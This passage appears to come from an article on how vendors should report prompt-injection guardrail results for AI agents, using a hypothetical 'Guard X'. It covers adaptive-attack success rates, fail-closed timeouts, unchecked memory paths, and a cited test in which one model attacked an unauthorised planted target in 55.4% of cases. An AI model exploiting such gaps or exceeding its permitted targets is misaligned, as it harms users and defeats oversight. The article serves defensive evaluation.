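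| False positives | number and source of harmless items, and how many the guardrail blocked or altered | 4 of 5,000 tool results from ordinary use. 12 of 400 texts written to resemble attacks |
| Task completion | harmless tasks completed with and without the guardrail; attacked tasks that were both safe and completed | Harmless: 805 of 1,000 runs with, 820 without (200 tasks, five runs each). Attacked: 438 of 600 with, 150 without |
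| Delay | p50 and p99 for a check and for a whole task, with hardware and load | One GPU, 16 agents at once. Check: 0.04 s and 0.31 s. Task: 21.9 s and 61 s with, 21.0 s and 58 s without |
| Memory and CPU | peak GPU memory, RAM, and CPU time per check | 1.9 GB, 0.8 GB, 0.02 s |
| Failure behaviour | fail-open or fail-closed, the time limit, and how often checks fail | Fail-closed after 0.5 s. 3 of 10,000 ordinary checks timed out, and so did 2 of the 600 attacks |

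The adaptive attacker broke 8.8% of scenarios, with an upper bound of 15.8%, far above the 0.5% bound for static attacks. The seven successes took between 11,000 and 12,000 queries in all, so the failure rate per query was about 0.06%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise Guard X as "99.94% robust" based on the same test, which is why the template includes scenarios and budgets.

The failure row shows that two attacks in the static test failed only because the check timed out and Guard X is fail-closed. A fail-open version would have passed both to the agent, which might have raised the ASR from zero to 0.3%. Checks on attacks also timed out about ten times as often as checks on ordinary content. With only two cases this could be chance, but the developer should find out whether something in those attacks slows the classifier down.

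The false positive rate seems consistent with the number of lost tasks. At 4 false positives in 5,000 checks, a task with 20 checks has a 1.6% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms are independent. That would interrupt about 13 of the 820 runs that the agent completes without the guardrail, and with the guardrail it completed 15 fewer. If it had completed 100 fewer, someone would need to look for damage that the false positive rate doesn't measure. The guardrail also flagged 12 of 400 texts that resemble attacks (3%), which should concern security teams, whose agents read such texts every day.

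The template includes exact versions because a model's name alone does not identify what someone tested. OpenAI published cards or updates for the GPT-6 family on 3 September and 7 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.998 on refusing severe biology requests in the September card and, according to 鲍, 0.980 in October. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 0.943 to 0.954 over the same period, so the test or the older model must have changed too. Scores from different cards may therefore not be comparable.

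### Rewriting three claims

The Guard X data support these versions of three common claims:

| Common claim | What the data support |
|---|---|
| "0% ASR" | "Guard X stopped all 600 static attacks (95% upper bound on the success rate: 0.5%). An adaptive attacker who knew its design broke 7 of 80 scenarios within 150 queries each." |
| "Negligible overhead" | "With 16 agents sharing one GPU, half of all checks took at most 0.04 seconds and 99% took at most 0.31 seconds. The median task took 21.9 seconds instead of 21.0. Guard X used 1.9 GB of GPU memory and blocked 4 of 5,000 harmless tool results." |
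| "Complete mitigation" | "Guard X makes it less likely that instructions in emails or files will trigger a payment. It does not stop every such attack, and it does not check stored memory or the agent's replies." |

The first claim is accurate for the static test and only needs the missing context. Whether the added time is "negligible" depends on the buyer. An extra second probably doesn't matter to someone whose agent sorts invoices overnight, but it could matter in a phone call with a customer. The developer should therefore publish the times and let buyers decide.

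A claim of "complete mitigation" would be false, even with a confidence bound, because seven attacks succeeded. Zero successes in 80 attempts wouldn't justify it either, because the unchecked paths would still be open. To make a claim without exceptions, the vendor needs a different safeguard, such as a rule in the payment tool that rejects every account not on file. It could then write that the agent cannot pay an unlisted account, as long as all payments go through that tool and nobody tampers with the list. Customers may find that narrower promise more useful.

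OpenAI's card has a good example of how to report a result of zero cautiously. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI writes that this doesn't prove Astra would respect every limit on its authority, because the test covers only two planted services in an unusual kind of task. OpenAI expanded its discussion of such limitations six days after publishing the card.

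In a public challenge to steal a secret from an email agent, none of 6,000 attempts succeeded. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 with a few protective rules in its prompt. Willison, a software developer who blogs about prompt injection, takes this as a sign that developers' efforts to train models against injections are working, but still advises against using such an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage.

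### Do full reports cost too much?

For a small company or research group worried about affording all this, the computing is probably the cheaper part. The 6,000 attempts in the challenge that Willison describes cost $500 in model use, or about 8 cents each. Filling in the template for Guard X takes at most about 27,000 agent runs, including those without the guardrail. At that price, the full set would cost around $2,300. Longer tasks would cost more, and the model that generates the adaptive attacks would add to the total.

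People's time is harder to save. Someone has to write or collect 600 independent attacks, label thousands of harmless items and check the judge. Many teams can't run a public contest with cash prizes. The objection is fair for a small open-source project.

The expense of testing doesn't justify leaving out numbers that the tester already has. OpenAI must know how many queries went into its averages, and any developer knows the guardrail's version, its threshold and what happens when a check times out. Developers can also run smaller versions of the expensive tests. A team that runs 59 independent attacks with no successes can report an upper bound of 5%, which is less impressive than "0% ASR" but gives readers much more information. The team can write "not tested" beside adaptive attacks and let buyers decide whether to pay for that test themselves. A vendor that sells its guardrail to banks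 has a much weaker excuse for reporting no result for adaptive attacks.

### Do full reports help attackers?

Some published details do help attackers. Nasr and colleagues broke the defense MELON more often when the attacker knew its design, so secrecy has some value. MELON still failed about three times out of four without that knowledge. Exact thresholds, time limits and successful attack texts could all save an attacker work, especially one who can practise on a copy of the guardrail.

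OpenAI publishes a summary of its safeguards report and keeps details that might help attackers in an internal version. Four outside red-teaming companies tested Astra's safeguards against jailbreaks and were told which layer had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary users don't get. The same division would work for guardrail reports. The public version could contain the counts, bounds, budgets, false positives and delays, and customers and outside testers could receive the threshold, the time limit and the attack texts in confidence.

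Attackers learn little about how to carry out an attack from a count, such as a report that attacks succeeded in 7 of 80 scenarios. Deciding whether to publish the paths that a guardrail doesn't check is harder, because an attacker who reads that it doesn't check stored memory knows where to try. But an attacker can often find such a gap with a few test messages, while a customer who doesn't know about it may leave it open for years. Vendors should at least tell every customer which paths are unchecked before the customer connects the agent to anything valuable.
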